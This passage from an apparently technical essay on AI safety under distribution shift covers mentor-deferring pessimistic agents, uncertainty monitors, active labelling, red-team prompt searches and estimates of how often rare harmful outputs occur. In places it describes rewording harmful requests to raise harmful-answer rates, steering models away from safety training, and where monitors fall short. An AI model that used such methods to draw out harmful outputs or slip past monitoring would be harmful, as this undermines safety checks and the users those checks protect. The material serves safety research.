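In the two-world argument, a learner that has never seen the request can do no better than toss a coin between responses A and B. Suppose there is also a third response, which tells the person to call an ambulance and follow the dispatcher's instructions, and we know its reward is 0.8 in both worlds. A pessimistic learner picks this response, because no mixture of A and B guarantees more than 0.5.

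Someone had to know the figure of 0.8 already, because the comparisons did not supply it. A default that is safe on most prompts may also be the worst choice on this one. Refusing to give medical advice does little harm when someone asks about a rash, but here it could lead to a death.

The default also takes effect only when something triggers it. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of emergency requests, and the model chooses at random on the rest. With a loss of 0.2 on each flagged request and an average of 0.5 on the others, the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. If the monitor flags only 10% of emergency requests, the average loss is 0.47. If the default is instead a refusal with a reward of 0, which is a loss of 1, the monitor that flags 90% raises the average loss to 0.95.

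An alternative to a fixed response is to ask someone. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a trusted mentor. The agent has a list of possible worlds and updates its belief in each one as it learns. At each step it

1. takes the most probable worlds until they hold more than a share β of its total belief,
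2. finds the policy with the best worst-case value over those worlds,
3. draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world, and
4. defers to the mentor if this figure beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0.

Now take any event that has not happened yet, such as the agent giving a certain kind of harmful advice. With probability at least

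1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent never causes that event for the first time by its own choice. Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world. The constant c is the relative weight it gives to a "doomed" world, which is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards.

The proof uses the two-world argument to show why the agent avoids the event. Nothing observed before the event can distinguish the doomed world from the true one, so the ratio of the agent's beliefs in them never changes. If β is high enough, the doomed world stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or defers, even if nobody has described the event to it or thought of it.

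The required β can be extreme, at least 0.9999999 for a 99% guarantee when w = 0.01 and c = 0.001. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The true world must be on the agent's list, and they have no practical algorithm for a rich list of worlds. The protection against an event ends once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it.

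For the emergency request, the mentor would also have to respond quickly. Deferring takes no time in the theory, but someone whose friend has stopped breathing cannot wait ten minutes for a doctor to join the chat.

### Recognising an unfamiliar prompt

Cohen and Hutter's agent has an exact measure of its uncertainty, but a real system has to estimate it. A common method is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses the largest difference between any two models' scores for a response, and suggests discarding or penalising responses where this difference is large. PEPO, which keeps only the probability on which several policies agree, could trigger an "I do not know" in a similar way.

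Much of the evidence on detection comes from images. *probly* (2026) compares how well methods separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. Ensembles clearly beat a single model. Evidential methods, which train one network to report its own uncertainty, were among the worst.

According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), uncertainty about a model's parameters becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulates. With enough of it, all plausible versions of the model give the same answer, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. An ensemble of networks that all represent the emergency as an ordinary medical question could therefore agree on the wrong answer.

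*StopLoss* (2026) tests monitors that predict during a task whether a language-model agent will fail. After five tool uses, the main ensemble ranked a failing run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement came from training the monitors, and combining them added only about 1.5 percentage points. Predicting failure is a different task from detecting unfamiliar situations, but 64% is too low for a monitor that has to catch emergencies. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) also describe good uncertainty estimates as a key challenge for large neural reward models.

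Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when the target is rare. If it flags 90% of emergency requests and 1% of everything else, then at one emergency per million prompts it flags about 11,000 ordinary prompts for each emergency it catches. A default that annoys users or takes up a doctor's time would be hard to sustain at that rate.

### Choosing what to label

New labels are more useful where the existing data are least informative. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) scores each candidate comparison by how poorly earlier comparisons cover its feature difference, and sends the highest-scoring ones to annotators. Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same measure of uncertainty as a penalty. In the paper's experiment, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%.

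*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics, points out that a comparison chosen for labelling should also have an uncertain outcome. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection rule that needs fewer labels on easier problems.

In the ambulance example, the method would pick pairs of responses that differ only in mentioning an ambulance. About 500 labels on such pairs would reduce the standard error of the ambulance weight to 0.1. The interval for the last pair in that example, which ran from −0.6 to 1.4, would then narrow to a width of about 0.4.

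If the reward is linear, those 500 comparisons can come from any prompts. But for everyday questions about headaches, calling an ambulance is usually bad advice, and annotators would mark it down. The model would then learn a negative weight for that advice, with a narrow interval, and apply it to the emergency. Some of the comparisons therefore have to come from emergency prompts.

The oracle bound from Gaikwad uses a majority vote to show what a developer gains from being able to recognise the prompts that matter. If each label favours the better response with probability ½ + ε, the majority of T labels is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). The earlier figure of 43 labels for the emergency request comes from this formula.

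A real flagger makes mistakes. If it catches only a share τ of the relevant prompts, the developer needs 1/τ times as many draws. Gaikwad's bound for this case does not count false alarms, which annotators also have to label. The table applies the calculation to the emergency request and adds two cheaper methods.

| Method | Prompts needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label every prompt | 43 million | 43 million |
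| Recognise every copy of the request and label each once | 43 million | 43 |
| Recognise 90% of copies, with 0.1% false alarms | 48 million | 48,000 |
| Recognise the first copy and have 43 people label it | 1 million | 43 |
| Write the request oneself | 1 | 43 |

A developer who can recognise the request when it appears in the pool needs fewer labels, but still has to wait for it to appear. Writing the request saves labels too, and avoids the wait. It works even if the pool could never have produced the request, but the developer has to think of the request, write a realistic version of it, and find annotators who know which response is better.

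### Searching for dangerous prompts

If nobody can think of the prompts that cause failures, a developer can search for them. Typically, one language model writes candidate prompts, another judges the responses, and the developer trains on the failures.

Testing several wordings of a request can reveal behaviour that testing only one would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to one request, but the estimate for one rewording of it was 28%.

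Training on the missing situations can work, as it did for the CoinRun agents, but it can also fix only the problems the developer found, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with tasks marked by year.

The search has its own distribution over prompts, which replaces ρ in the coverage ratio. A search for medical emergencies might produce the emergency request once in 100 attempts, 10,000 times as often as waiting for it to appear. A search for requests about weapons would probably never produce the emergency request. A search can therefore greatly improve coverage for the kinds of failure its designers had in mind, while leaving it unchanged for other kinds.

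*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that a search can miss failures by looking at the wrong kind of input or by stopping before it reaches the worst one. A search can also find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, in which case training on what the search finds cannot make anyone confident that a system will never behave catastrophically.

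For some models, no feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. The probability of the chosen output is still easy to estimate, because treating the hash as random gives about 1 in 2^256. This is one reason to estimate the rate of a failure directly instead of searching for an example.

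### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives a bad response to a particular prompt, or because the prompt itself is rare. Most recent methods deal with rare bad responses.

Harmful answers are more common than single tests suggest. Angell and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most likely response to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

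To avoid drawing so many samples, they alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

This uses the reweighting step from the derivation of the coverage coefficient for a different purpose. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that look likely to end in a failure.

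Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use safety training itself to make failures common enough to count. Let M be a model before safety training and N the same model afterwards. For each next token, they define a family of models by

log p_a = log p_M + a × (log p_M − log p_N) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

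Setting a = −1 gives N, a = 0 gives M, and positive values move the model further from safety. The method samples responses at one positive value of a, measures the failure rate, and extrapolates the logarithm of that rate back along a straight line. One batch of samples is enough because the slope of the line can be calculated from the same failed responses, by averaging how quickly the probability of each one changes with a.

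In the main example, a model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At a = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate for N would be 0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 95,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Measuring rates this low directly can take hundreds of thousands of samples. However, all the tests used fixed prompts, short pieces of code and variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model.

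Coverage matters here too. In one task, none of the faulty programs that N wrote appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting then estimated the failure rate at 1.3% of its true value, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. In another task, where 12% of N's failures had a match, extrapolation also gave far too low an estimate, 12% of the true rate. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which uses a related method, describes how this can happen. If the less safe model always says "numbskull" and the deployed model's rare insult is "buffoon", mixing the two models makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation misses "buffoon".

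*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates failures over a range of prompts by working out each test prompt's probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolating from the ten worst prompts. It assumes that −ln p for the worst prompt in n falls as a power of n. For example, suppose the worst 1% of prompts have p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 0.1% have p of at least 1 in 1,000. Looking at prompts ten times rarer has multiplied −ln p by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold steps would reduce it to about 3.9, which predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has p of at least about 2%.

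For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Such forecasts can also help to plan a search. They correctly identified whether a cheaper or a more expensive model for writing prompts was the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

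The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and even then it can miss the emergency request. A test set of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of containing it, and the other prompts may show a smooth trend with no sign of it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that these forecasts are usually too high, but can be too low when the test set misses a rare type of prompt with a high failure rate. It proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which covers the same idea, notes that forecasts beyond the observed range still need assumptions about the tail. It does not test shifts that nobody anticipated.

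Methods that use a model's internals might eventually estimate the chance of a failure without first finding one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make a small language model choose a particular token, for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Searching over inputs often found no example of the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero. The paper's own method works with the model's activations and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that a chance of 1 in 100 million, for instance, becomes eight successive chances of 1 in 10. But it samples activations from an assumed distribution, and some estimates were far too low where that distribution fitted badly.

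Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, replace sampling with an approximate description of the activations, which they follow from layer to layer. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated becomes rarer. So far it works for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Language models have learned weights, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of real prompts.

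An estimated failure rate can show that a model is not ready for release or that a fix has worked. But the developer cannot work out the right response from the rate alone, so someone still has to supply the fix.

### Limiting what one decision can do

A developer can also restrict what the system can do. Suppose an agent pays invoices and gets 0.1% of them wrong, an average of 10 errors in 10,000 payments. If the payment software rejects anything above £100, those errors cost at most £1,000 on average, whatever invoices arrive. The £100 limit does not depend on the training data, because the software enforces it outside the model.

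But if one misunderstanding affects every payment, the agent could still lose £1 million in payments of £100. The developer would also need a limit on the total, or someone to check the accounts before much money has gone out. In Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings, reducing the largest loss from one decision by a factor of 1,000 helps as much as retraining 1,000 times faster.

Buhl and colleagues apply such limits to their AI research system. Besides the copy that works in the offline data centre, they envisage a second one that answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The company logs and monitors its conversations. The system can then affect the outside world only through what people read, and the developers ask it only about topics where they expect human judgement to be fairly unbiased. The argument assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman, because a sufficiently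 persuasive report could do great harm.

Using restrictions in place of data coverage assumes that they hold for everything the model might do. This assumption can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the configuration error behind the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated.

Limits of this kind help little with the emergency request, because the model's only action is to send a short message and the harm comes from the reader's situation. A developer could have software detect such requests and connect the person to an emergency dispatcher, but this is another safe default, and it works only if the software recognises the request.
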